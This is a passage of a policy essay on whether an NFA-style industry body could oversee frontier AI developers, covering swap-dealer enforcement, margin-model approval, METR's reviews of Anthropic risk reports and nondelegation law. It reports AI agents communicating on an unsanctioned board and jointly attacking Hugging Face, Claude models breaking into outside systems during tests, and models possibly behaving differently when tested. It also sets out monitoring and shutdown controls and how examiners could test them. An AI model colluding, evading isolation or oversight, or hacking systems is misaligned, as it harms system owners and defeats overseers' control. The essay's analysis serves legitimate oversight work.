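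The Goldman case followed a similar course. Before agreeing to a swap, a dealer must tell the customer its mid-market value, an estimate that leaves out the dealer's markup. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs & Co. LLC* (2023) records that Goldman gave a wrong figure or none more than a million times after 2013. Goldman discovered some of these failures only because NFA examiners or CFTC investigators asked questions. The examiners also found that Goldman had failed to collect and post some of the margin its swaps required.

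The NFA brought its own case against Goldman in March 2022. FindKnowDo's *Swap Dealer Settles NFA Margin, Business Conduct Violations* describes a $2.5 million settlement with an unnamed dealer on closely matching charges, so the dealer was probably Goldman. In September 2023 the CFTC fined Goldman $30 million and thanked the NFA for its help (CFTC, 2023). The CFTC's case was broader than the NFA's and included more than 20 million swaps that Goldman had reported wrongly, late or not at all. In April 2023 the CFTC had already fined the bank $15 million for other violations of its rules on dealing with swap customers (CFTC, 2023, separate announcement).

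The NFA sometimes fines a firm more than the CFTC does. In January 2023 it fined the swap dealer StoneX Markets $1 million, partly for failing to tell customers that StoneX had departed from its usual way of calculating margin (NFA, 2023). The CFTC fined StoneX only $650,000, according to FinanceFeeds' *CFTC fines StoneX Markets $650K for disclosure lapses*. By 2025 StoneX's chief risk officer had a seat on the NFA's board, as did a Goldman partner. The NFA will evidently punish firms important enough to be on its board, at least with fines of this size. Mondaq's *Swap Dealer Settles Charges for Violating Swap Margin Requirements* describes another dealer that paid $900,000 over a poorly tested margin model.

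The CFTC acted in the most serious cases. In 2020 the Bank of Nova Scotia paid it $50 million for seven years of violations that included false or misleading statements to CFTC investigators (CFTC, 2020). In 2022 the CFTC ordered 11 financial institutions to pay more than $710 million because their staff had done business over WhatsApp and other unapproved channels and the firms had not kept records of those communications (CFTC, 2022).

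This record supports Thomas's plan to leave the heaviest penalties to the supervisor. The NFA's examiners contributed to the Goldman case, and the CFTC imposed a penalty about twelve times as large as the NFA's probable fine. But an AI body that worked this way would deter large developers only while its supervisor was willing to punish them. In September 2025, Claims Journal reported CFTC settlements of $5 million with UBS, $1.5 million with Citigroup and $500,000 each with three other firms. The violations differed from the earlier ones, so the smaller sums don't prove that the agency had become more lenient. However, Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* notes that the CFTC was down to a single commissioner, who promised "the minimum effective dose of regulation".

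### Expelling one developer in a dozen

When the NFA expels a small trading advisor, more than 2,800 members remain and the advisor's clients can hire another one. If an AI body had a dozen members and one of them served a quarter of the market, expelling it would force thousands of businesses to move to other models and retest their software. Government agencies would also need a replacement, and the remaining developers might not have enough computing capacity for everyone. The developer would know this and might reasonably assume that the body would not expel it.

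The NFA has the same difficulty with its largest members, because expelling a big bank would disrupt the companies that use the bank's swaps to manage risk. It settled the Wells Fargo, Goldman and StoneX cases in exchange for money and, in at least one case, promises of improvement.

The threat of suspending a single model is more believable. The export controls on Fable 5 showed that the government could take a leading model off the market while its developer stayed in business. But according to Thomas, the restrictions ended through informal negotiations, so the episode gives less reason to expect that a suspension would follow clear rules or last until the developer had fixed the problem.

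An industry body could also restrict a developer's growth, as the NFA did when it stopped Peregrine from taking on new introducing brokers. An AI body might stop a developer from signing new customers for a model, or delay approval of its next one. Existing customers would keep their service, but the developer would lose ground to its rivals for as long as the restriction lasted. The penalty would also grow with the company without anyone recalculating a fine, because a month's delay costs a developer with $100 billion in revenue more than one with $10 billion.

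### Why nuclear operators put pressure on one another

US nuclear operators have policed one another in a small group for more than forty years. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. As Thomas notes, direct regulation and insurance had failed to prevent the accident. The operators saw that another accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them, so each had a strong interest in how the others ran their reactors.

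INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other operators to each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plant and shows the industry's chief executives how their plants compare, but it doesn't publish the grades. An executive whose plant scores badly has to face the other chief executives, whose businesses the plant endangers. The grades also affect what a plant pays the industry's mutual insurer.

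No agency supervises INPO by approving its standards or hearing appeals from its decisions, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closely monitors the same plants and can shut them down. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO criticized operations for years without getting the owner to fix them. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that its senior management was at fault, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Pressure from other operators was much more effective after a public regulator closed the plant.

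AI developers share some of this danger. After the government restricted Anthropic's models, it put similar pressure on OpenAI, so one company's model can bring government pressure on another. But AI developers compete much more than nuclear operators did, and if a developer's model were suspended, its customers would go straight to rivals. Those rivals would have less reason to help the developer fix the problem, and the developer would have more reason to hide it from them.

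Competition would also make it harder to copy INPO's inspection teams. An engineer from one utility can walk through another's control room without learning much that would help their employer win customers, but an OpenAI engineer who examined an unreleased Google model might learn how Google had trained it. An AI body would need permanent examiners for that work, even if it let developers compare their overall grades.

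Insurance would probably also help less. Thomas reports that the private pool of nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while insurers cover a single commercial aircraft for $750 million to $2 billion. The government provides another layer of nuclear coverage because private insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. A developer's premium would therefore reflect only a small part of the damage its worst accident could do.

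### Fewer companies to watch

Thomas argues that a small membership would be easier to watch, and the staffing ratios support him. His levy could pay for 150 engineers, or more than 12 for each of a dozen developers, while the NFA has several firms for every employee. Examiners could work at every company throughout the year and get to know its staff and its models.

The swap dealer cases suggest that close attention isn't enough. Goldman was one of the best-known firms in the industry and had disclosed many of its reporting problems in its annual compliance reports since 2013, but for more than six years it failed to take the steps needed to fix them. The NFA settled the Wells Fargo case five years after the trade. AI developers replace their models so quickly that a penalty after five years would concern a system hardly anyone still used. An AI body would need to set deadlines for correcting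 problems and automatically restrict developers that missed them.

The rivalry Thomas counts on to encourage enforcement should help when the members differ. A developer that had already paid for strong security, for example, would want its competitors to meet the same standard. Rivalry works less well when the members share the same weakness. On the day the CFTC fined Goldman $30 million, it also fined JPMorgan $15 million and Bank of America $8 million for failures in swap reporting. By the CFTC's count, JPMorgan had mishandled more than 40 million transactions and Bank of America nearly 4 million. None of the three had much reason to ask for stricter enforcement of a rule it was breaking. The order against Goldman credits the bank, the NFA's examiners and the CFTC's investigators with finding the violations, and mentions no complaint from a competitor.

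## Whether AI safety can be examined the way futures firms are

Examiners could count the mistakes in Goldman's swap reporting because CFTC rules specify what a correct report contains, and a bank balance is even easier to check. There is no comparable standard for when an AI model is safe to release.

The Council on Foreign Relations article says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Once models reach the top score on a test, the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Published results often omit their uncertainty. A certificate also describes a model only as it was on the day of the test, and the developer may change the model a week later.

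Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because their claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. Companies do publish scores on tests of whether a model behaves as they intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model well behaved or just taught it to score well. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence first and leave formal auditing until there are standards to audit against.

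If that is right, an industry body founded now would have examiners but few rules for them to apply. However, the NFA also decides whether large banks' mathematical models are good enough to rely on, which is closer to this problem than checking firms' finances.

### How the NFA approves a dealer's model

Two firms that trade a swap privately may owe each other money for years. The CFTC describes initial margin as collateral to cover the losses that could build up if one firm defaults and the other has to close out the trade.

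The CFTC's *Calculation of initial margin* requires a dealer to calculate initial margin every business day, using either a fixed table or its own risk-based model. Under the table, margin for a swap on shares is 15 percent of the swap's face value, or $15 million on a $100 million swap. A model that accounts for how those shares usually move and for offsetting trades might put it at $8 million. The dealer would rather tie up less money, which is a good reason for someone else to check the model.

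The CFTC's *Margin Requirements for Uncleared Swaps for Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2016) set the standards for these models, and the agency gave the NFA the job of approving them. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The dealer builds a model that meets the CFTC's standard. The margin has to cover the possible loss over ten business days with 99 percent confidence. The model must use between one and five years of price data, including a period of severe market stress.
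2. People at the dealer who did not build the model check its theory, compare it with other models and test its predictions against what prices actually did.
3. The dealer applies to the NFA and has to demonstrate that the model meets the standard. NFA staff review the application, and the dealer can't use the model until it has written approval.
4. After approval, the dealer keeps testing the model and reports on its performance. It must give 60 days' notice before it extends the model to a new type of product or makes a change that would materially alter the margin.

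Mondaq's *NFA Proposes Interpretive Notice on Certain IM Model Related Filings* describes a late fee of $1,000 per business day, which is trivial for a large bank. The NFA's stronger threat is to withdraw its approval of a dealer's initial margin model, which would force the dealer to go back to calculating margin from the standardized table.

The NFA also relies on the dealer's own staff. In 2021 it let dealers add security-based swaps, such as swaps on a single company's shares, to their approved margin models. According to FindKnowDo's *NFA Allows SDs to Include SBS in Initial Margin Calculations*, the dealer's model risk team first had to approve the change, give a preliminary positive opinion or waive its review. A waiver is a weak check, but the arrangement identifies who in the firm is responsible for the decision, and the NFA can ask them about it later.

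### Testing a prediction against what happened

The NFA's reviewers can eventually check a model against market results, so they do not have to settle every argument about theory. If a model estimates with 99 percent confidence that a set of trades will lose no more than $10 million in a day, losses should exceed that amount on about one day in a hundred, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days.

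If losses exceed that figure eight or more times in a year, either the dealer has been very unlucky or its model underestimates losses. With a sound model, this would happen in only about 0.4 percent of years, assuming that one day's result doesn't affect the next. Tests of ten-day margin need more care because the ten-day periods overlap, but the logic is the same. Comparing past predictions with outcomes in this way is called backtesting.

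In July 2020 the CFTC adopted capital rules for swap dealers. Capital is the firm's own money, which absorbs its losses, whereas margin is collateral for specific trades. The Federal Register's *Capital Requirements of Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2020) covers several kinds of model. Some estimate ordinary trading losses, as in the example above. Others repeat the calculation with data from a period of market stress, or estimate what the dealer would lose if the firms it trades with did not pay.

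A dealer can ask either the CFTC or the NFA to approve these models. According to a CFTC staff letter, the NFA's approval counts only if the CFTC has found the NFA's requirements and review process comparable to its own. CFTC staff made that finding on January 12, 2021 (Sullivan & Cromwell, *CFTC Approves NFA's Swap Dealer Model Review Process*, 2021). The CFTC then confirmed in *Release Number 8350-21* that it would accept models the NFA had approved.

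The supervisor wrote a standard, compared the private body's process with it, and only then let the private body approve anything. This is a sensible order for an AI body to copy, but it requires a supervisor that knows enough to write its own standard.

### How the NFA learned to do this

The NFA had almost no experience with swaps in 2010. It spent about three years checking swap dealers' policies and compliance before it began reviewing their margin models in 2016 and their capital models in 2021, so its staff already knew the firms when they had to assess the models.

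An AI body could start the same way, with procedures first and harder technical judgments later. It probably could not take eleven years.

The NFA also had two advantages that Sexton's account leaves out. Bank regulators had been reviewing banks' trading-risk models since the 1990s, so the NFA could learn an established method instead of inventing one. Many dealers also use the same basic design to calculate margin, the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM), which the swaps industry's trade association maintains. Reviewers who understood SIMM could concentrate on how each dealer had applied it. Dealers don't even have to notify the NFA when a new version of SIMM comes out, according to FindKnowDo's *NFA to Require Electronic Filing of Initial Margin Model-related Notices*.

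AI developers have no shared design of this kind and guard the details of their training. Cotra says that competitors struggle to share detailed safety information privately, so they mostly learn about one another's work from public papers and reports, which usually lack the detail needed to copy a method. An examiner would have to start over at each new developer.

### Catastrophes do not supply test data

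Much of the NFA's process could carry over to AI. A developer could have its safety argument checked by people outside the training team, submit it for approval, report how its safeguards perform, and give notice before a major change.

The fixed table may be the most useful part to copy. A dealer that can't defend its own model can keep trading by using the table, a cruder and usually more expensive method that the regulator already trusts. Similarly, a developer that couldn't support its own safety argument might have to accept standard restrictions, such as keeping the AI model off the open internet and having a person approve certain actions. Examiners should then be more willing to reject a weak argument, because doing so wouldn't take the AI model off the market. Someone would still have to show that the standard restrictions were strict enough.

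Backtesting does not carry over to AI safety, at least for the harms that worry people most. Markets produce new prices every day, and the data include some very bad days. No AI catastrophe of the kind these proposals are meant to prevent has happened, so predictions about one cannot be tested against past data.

Waiting for a clean record would not help much. An examiner relying only on the track record would need about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that one developer's yearly chance of causing one was below 1 in 1,000. A dozen developers together would take 250 years to accumulate that record, and their models would have to stay equally safe throughout.

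Dealers' models are also least reliable on the worst days, which is why the margin rule requires data from a period of stress. That data exists because prices are recorded even when markets are under stress. But a much more capable AI model may do things that no earlier model could do, so data about earlier models could be a poor guide.

Smaller claims are easier to test. Suppose a developer says its monitoring catches 95 percent of a model's attempts to get around a restriction. An examiner could insert records of 200 such attempts into the monitoring system and count how many it flags. If it flags 170 instead of about 190, the claim is wrong. The examiner's examples might be easier or harder to spot than real attempts, but the developer has at least made a prediction that can be tested without waiting for an accident.

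### What METR could establish in 2026

METR's firmest findings of the year came from investigating an incident after it had happened. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, went to OpenAI to investigate the agents' behavior. They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

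OpenAI had published its own technical report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report left the most important questions mostly unanswered and contrasted it with METR's. Mowshowitz is a commentator who often criticizes the labs, but the comparison is still good evidence for using outside examiners, because three people with access to the records learned a great deal in under a week.

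But they were reconstructing events, while an examiner working before a release has to predict them. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much harder prediction is.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as a chain of claims. Two of these are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behavior. A blog post on the 186-page document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

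On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

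The reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. A futures examiner could hardly approve a broker's customer funds after rejecting much of the case for approving them. The review is still useful because the reviewers found that the conclusion would stop holding once the models become more capable.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". The internal report included some examples that the public version left out, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing.

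An examiner depends more on the developer for information once its own tests can't measure the limits of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities with those tests. METR still judged, partly from a small amount of information that Anthropic had provided, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

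Models may also behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested, whereas a bank balance stays the same when an examiner checks it. METR's (2026) main disagreement in March with Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was about this possible change in behavior, and Anthropic's August report lists it among its limitations.

METR has also been willing to criticize a developer's evidence. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

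By November, METR had much better access, but that did not produce a clear answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. The August report records that Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, whereas a swap dealer can't change the 99 percent confidence level in the margin rule.

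According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Confidentiality would be a bigger problem for an industry body, because the competitors Anthropic was worried about would have seats on its board. Its examiners could see the evidence, but its directors might have to act on the examiners' findings without seeing it.

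Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. But the prompts and code from the August investigation were not published, and Anthropic's reason for the November redactions had some merit. Some findings will have to stay secret for everyone's safety. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas an AI body's would, and foreign spies would target it.

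### Procedures an examiner could check now

Compliance with a stated procedure is easier to examine than safety. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles models during research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model must be reviewed before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

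OpenAI had adopted another precise rule in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, they halt the process that triggered it.

An examiner wouldn't need a settled science of AI risk to test these commitments:

| OpenAI's commitment | A check an examiner could run | What the check would leave open |
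|---|---|---|
| No live internet access during frontier training | Run a harmless program inside the training environment that tries to contact the examiner's own server | Whether a capable model could find a route the program did not try |
| Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision | Order stops at random times and time them | Whether staff would decide to stop a dangerous job soon enough |
| A flagged process halts after 30 minutes unless the alert is false | Compare the times of alerts and halts, and judge a sample of dismissed alerts again | What the monitoring never flagged |
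| Review before staff use and before release | Check the dates and interview the reviewers | Whether the reviewers made the right decision |

The internet test most resembles a bank confirmation, because the evidence would arrive on a server the examiner controls. If that server received a signal, the developer could not explain it away with a document.

These checks would be worth doing, and most would be cheap, but they could give false comfort. NFA auditors completed the standard steps at Peregrine while its owner was stealing customers' money. A developer could follow all these procedures and still release a dangerous model, because none of them measures how dangerous the model is.

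OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in the other two industries. For now, an examiner could confirm that the documentation existed before the run started, but would often have to judge whether it was convincing.

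### Records that could play the part of the bank

The NFA's daily balance checks rely on banks' records. AI developers have enormous records of what their models do, but they keep those records themselves, and even an honest developer can search them badly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering records to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

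Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Preparing the records METR requested had exposed a gap in the company's own search before METR read any of them.

An examiner shouldn't rely only on a search that the developer designed and ran with its own model. The examiner would do better to run a different search over the full set of transcripts, preferably with another developer's model, than to read a random sample. If the examiner read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the initial scan did not flag and found nothing wrong, as many as 1 in 1,000, or about 472,000, could still be bad.

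The developer would also have to hand over the full set, and an outside record of computing could help the examiner check that it had. Suppose a cloud provider's records show that a developer used 100 million hours of chip time in a quarter, but the developer's list of training runs and other jobs accounts for 70 million. The examiner can ask about the other 30 million. A company that owns its data centers has no cloud provider, but it may still buy electricity from a utility, whose meter would give a rough check.

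Computing records would give an examiner almost no information about what a model had learned. The examiner also couldn't use the total computing used to detect that one transcript was missing from millions, because a short conversation uses very little computing.

Tests that the examiner designs and runs would cover some of what the records can't. The tests should stay secret, as Hassabis proposes, and the examiner would need guaranteed access to the models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, developers currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements.

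Testing a model's hacking skills is more dangerous than confirming a futures firm's bank balance. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported an incident during its own testing of Mythos 5. An AI body would need to examine its own test environments at least as carefully as it examined the developers.

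### Examinations and release dates

The NFA and CME together examined each futures broker about once a year in the late 2010s. On that schedule, an examiner who assessed Opus 4.6 at Anthropic in February 2026 would return a year later, when Mythos 5 was already eight months old.

METR works faster than that but still falls behind. It published its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 a month after the version it first received. On May 8, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's other February report, only a month before the test of Mythos 5. The August report covered models as of July 15, and METR's two reviews of it appeared 97 and 113 days after that date. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5, which the report did not cover.

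The delay matters mainly because METR's October conclusion depended on the models' limited abilities. A finding like that should expire when a more capable model arrives, even if the certificate's expiry date has not passed.

Keeping examiners on site would shorten the delay. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic began in October to give six METR staff company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Examiners already on site can look at a model while it is still in training, and don't have to spend the first week learning where the records are. But they may become friendly with the developer's staff, and the developer can end a voluntary arrangement.

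The NFA's rule on changes to margin models offers another way to keep up, but the notice period would have to be shorter. Sixty days is twice as long as the review period Hassabis proposes for a whole new model, and a developer that made a major change every two months would always be waiting for approval. The NFA avoids some of this delay by not requiring notice for each new version of SIMM. An AI body could similarly approve a range of minor updates in advance and require new tests only for changes outside that range. To set the range, its examiners would have to know which changes can make a model more dangerous, and sometimes they could find out only by testing the model again.

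## Whether federal override would hold up in law and in practice

A private organization may use government power only if a public agency controls it, so an industry body without that control could lose in court the first time it blocked a release, even if its tests were excellent. Agency control also helps protect members from antitrust suits, and it is the main remedy if the body is too lenient. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has supervised the NFA since the early 1980s, but recent rulings on similar bodies cast doubt on parts of the arrangement, and the CFTC has lost many of its staff.

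### What the Constitution requires of a supervisor

The private nondelegation doctrine stops Congress and federal agencies from handing government power to a private body that no agency supervises. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two coal cases. In the first, in 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and mine workers negotiate wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because companies would be regulating their own competitors. A start-up that had to follow safety rules written only by six large AI developers could make the same complaint.

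Congress revised the law, and in 1940 the Court upheld part of the new version. Boards of producers could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

The Court returned to the doctrine in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Phone companies pay into a fund that makes service affordable across the country. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and sets the final rate the companies pay. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court said the FCC's approval was enough, because the estimates "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

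So the agency must hold the power to decide, but it could apparently pass this part of the test even if it reviewed proposals quickly and with little care.

### Penalties that take effect before review

The coal and telephone cases concerned prices and fees. Courts have found it harder to decide when a private body may punish someone.

FINRA tried to expel the broker Alpine Securities through an expedited process, partly over Alpine's fees. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, barred FINRA from enforcing any expulsion of Alpine until the SEC had reviewed it. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA could not "unilaterally expel a member" without that review.

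The order covered only expulsion. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, an expelled firm has to close its securities business, and a later win before the SEC would not bring the business back. But if the SEC cancels a fine, the firm gets its money back.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. The Justice Department had called the case an "especially poor vehicle for review" because Alpine had already won on private nondelegation, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). The case went back to the trial court, so the 2024 decision is still preliminary. On the day of the denial, FINRA proposed giving firms facing certain penalties more time to seek SEC review, as Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025) reports.

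Horse racing has produced a sharper disagreement. In 2020 Congress gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of proposing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against the Authority's enforcement powers in June 2026. The Authority could investigate, fine and sue without asking the FTC first, and the FTC could not overrule its decision to bring a case. Its penalties took effect immediately unless the FTC or an administrative judge suspended them.

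The FTC could reverse a penalty, but the Fifth Circuit thought such review came too late. The court also observed that a person under investigation might settle just to end the matter, and then the FTC would never review the case.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Kentucky, Michigan and Tennessee, upheld the same law. It found FTC review sufficient and noted that the FTC could tighten its control by rule, for example by requiring the Authority to ask permission before pursuing a case. The challengers had attacked the whole law, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. A trainer contesting a single penalty would have less to prove.

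Parties to both cases asked the Supreme Court to step in, and by early September it had not decided whether to do so. The federal government defends the law. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) says the Authority proposes rules and assists the FTC, which makes it sound much less independent than the Fifth Circuit thought.

### The NFA under these rulings

None of these rulings concerned the NFA, but its procedure for expelling a firm resembles what worried the judges. Unless the CFTC grants a delay, an expelled broker must stop doing business 30 days after the notice, even if its appeal to the CFTC is still pending.

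The NFA could defend this by pointing out that the CFTC can intervene during those 30 days, and some judges might accept that. But if the CFTC does nothing, the broker closes even though no public official has decided that it should. In *Alpine*, the D.C. Circuit wanted a public official to decide before the firm was closed.

The NFA's rule-making raises a similar doubt. Under the ten-day provision, a rule can bind members because the CFTC stayed silent, which is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's phrase about an agency's say-so. The CFTC could reply that silence is a decision and that it can cancel the rule later. Thomas is stricter, holding that no industry body's rule may take effect without government approval, and adds that some courts expect the supervisor to be able to edit the rules. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit objected to the racing law because the FTC could not edit the Authority's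 rules, and Congress responded by letting the FTC modify them. The CFTC can order changes to NFA rules on only a few subjects.

The CFTC's power over discipline helps the NFA. The CFTC could require the NFA to change its disciplinary procedure, much as the Sixth Circuit said the FTC could do in racing. The CFTC can also remove a director who willfully refuses to enforce the rules. The National HBPA, a horsemen's association that challenged the racing law, says in *HBPA Confident That 5th Circuit Will Rule HISA Unconstitutional a Third Time* that the FTC can't appoint or remove the racing Authority's directors, and uses this to distinguish the Authority from the telephone nonprofit.

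The CFTC could fix the weakest point without new legislation by delaying NFA expulsions until it has ruled on them. That would bring back the automatic delays that Congress ended in 1986. The CFTC might limit the risk to customers by promising to rule within ten days and letting the NFA stop the firm from accepting new deposits until then.

An AI body would face the same choice over a dangerous model. The *Alpine* reasoning might allow it to suspend one model from a developer that sells several, since the company would survive to appeal. A start-up with a single model could argue that suspension amounted to expulsion. But if the suspension had to wait for review, thousands of people could use or copy the model in the meantime. The supervising agency would need someone who could make an emergency decision within hours.

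### Critics on both sides of the doctrine

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that no redesign would help because FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who exercise significant federal authority to take office in specified ways, normally by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. FINRA's examiners and rule-writers enforce federal law, but none of them took office that way. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

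That argument would apply almost word for word to the NFA. But the D.C. Circuit did not decide the Appointments Clause question in *Alpine*, so FINRA's structure remains in place. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) describes it as a private corporation continuing a centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation. The NFA could say something similar about the futures exchanges, which had legal authority over their members by 1859. An AI body would have no such history, so its legal defense would depend more on how closely its supervisor controlled it.

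The Cato Institute accepts that close supervision can satisfy the courts but warns that it would undermine self-regulation. When Congress first regulated stock exchanges in 1934, it left most of the regulating to the exchanges themselves. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, said government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". After Congress strengthened the SEC in 1975, the agency also put informal pressure on the exchanges. The private bodies survived, but the government increasingly made their decisions.

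On this account, a loosely supervised AI body uses public power without answering to the public, but tight supervision subjects it to the approvals, appeals and delays that it was supposed to avoid.

Cato would therefore split the work among several private bodies, each overseen by a federal agency with expertise in its field. A body for cyber risks might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards for testing them. The private bodies could update tests freely, but any decision to compel disclosure, impose a penalty or keep a model off the market would either be made by a federal agency or take effect only after prompt, independent review. Congress would set deadlines for the reviews in advance.

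This division of decisions is sensible, and a single industry body could adopt it too. If the body revised 200 tests a year and blocked two models, the agency could approve most of the revisions in batches and save its time for the two blocked models. Having several bodies is harder to defend. A frontier model can write malware and answer questions about biological viruses, so its developer would need approval from more than one body, and no existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Cato also concedes that developers might seek out the most lenient body.

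Frazier doubts that the US government could do the auditing itself, and adds that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than a government one. But according to Legal Theory Blog, the paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things* finds the case for delegation incomplete, because audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed and run into constitutional obstacles, which its advocates may not fully acknowledge.

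Thomas acknowledges most of the obstacles. In his plan, the supervisor approves every rule, can write rules itself and imposes the heaviest penalties. These powers address much of what the Fifth Circuit objected to, though the private body would still choose whom to investigate. Thomas also worries that the supervisor might edit rules for political reasons, so he would confine its edits to the body's assigned subjects, require it to explain them and let courts settle disputes. Congress would have to draft those limits carefully, because a court might find that they left the supervisor too little control.

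### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason. The decision overruled a 1935 case that Congress had relied on when it created independent commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Court treated writing binding regulations, holding in-house trials and suing in federal court as executive power that the president must control. The SEC and the CFTC do all three, and an AI supervisor probably would too.

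On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", and a new AI agency could hardly claim such a tradition.

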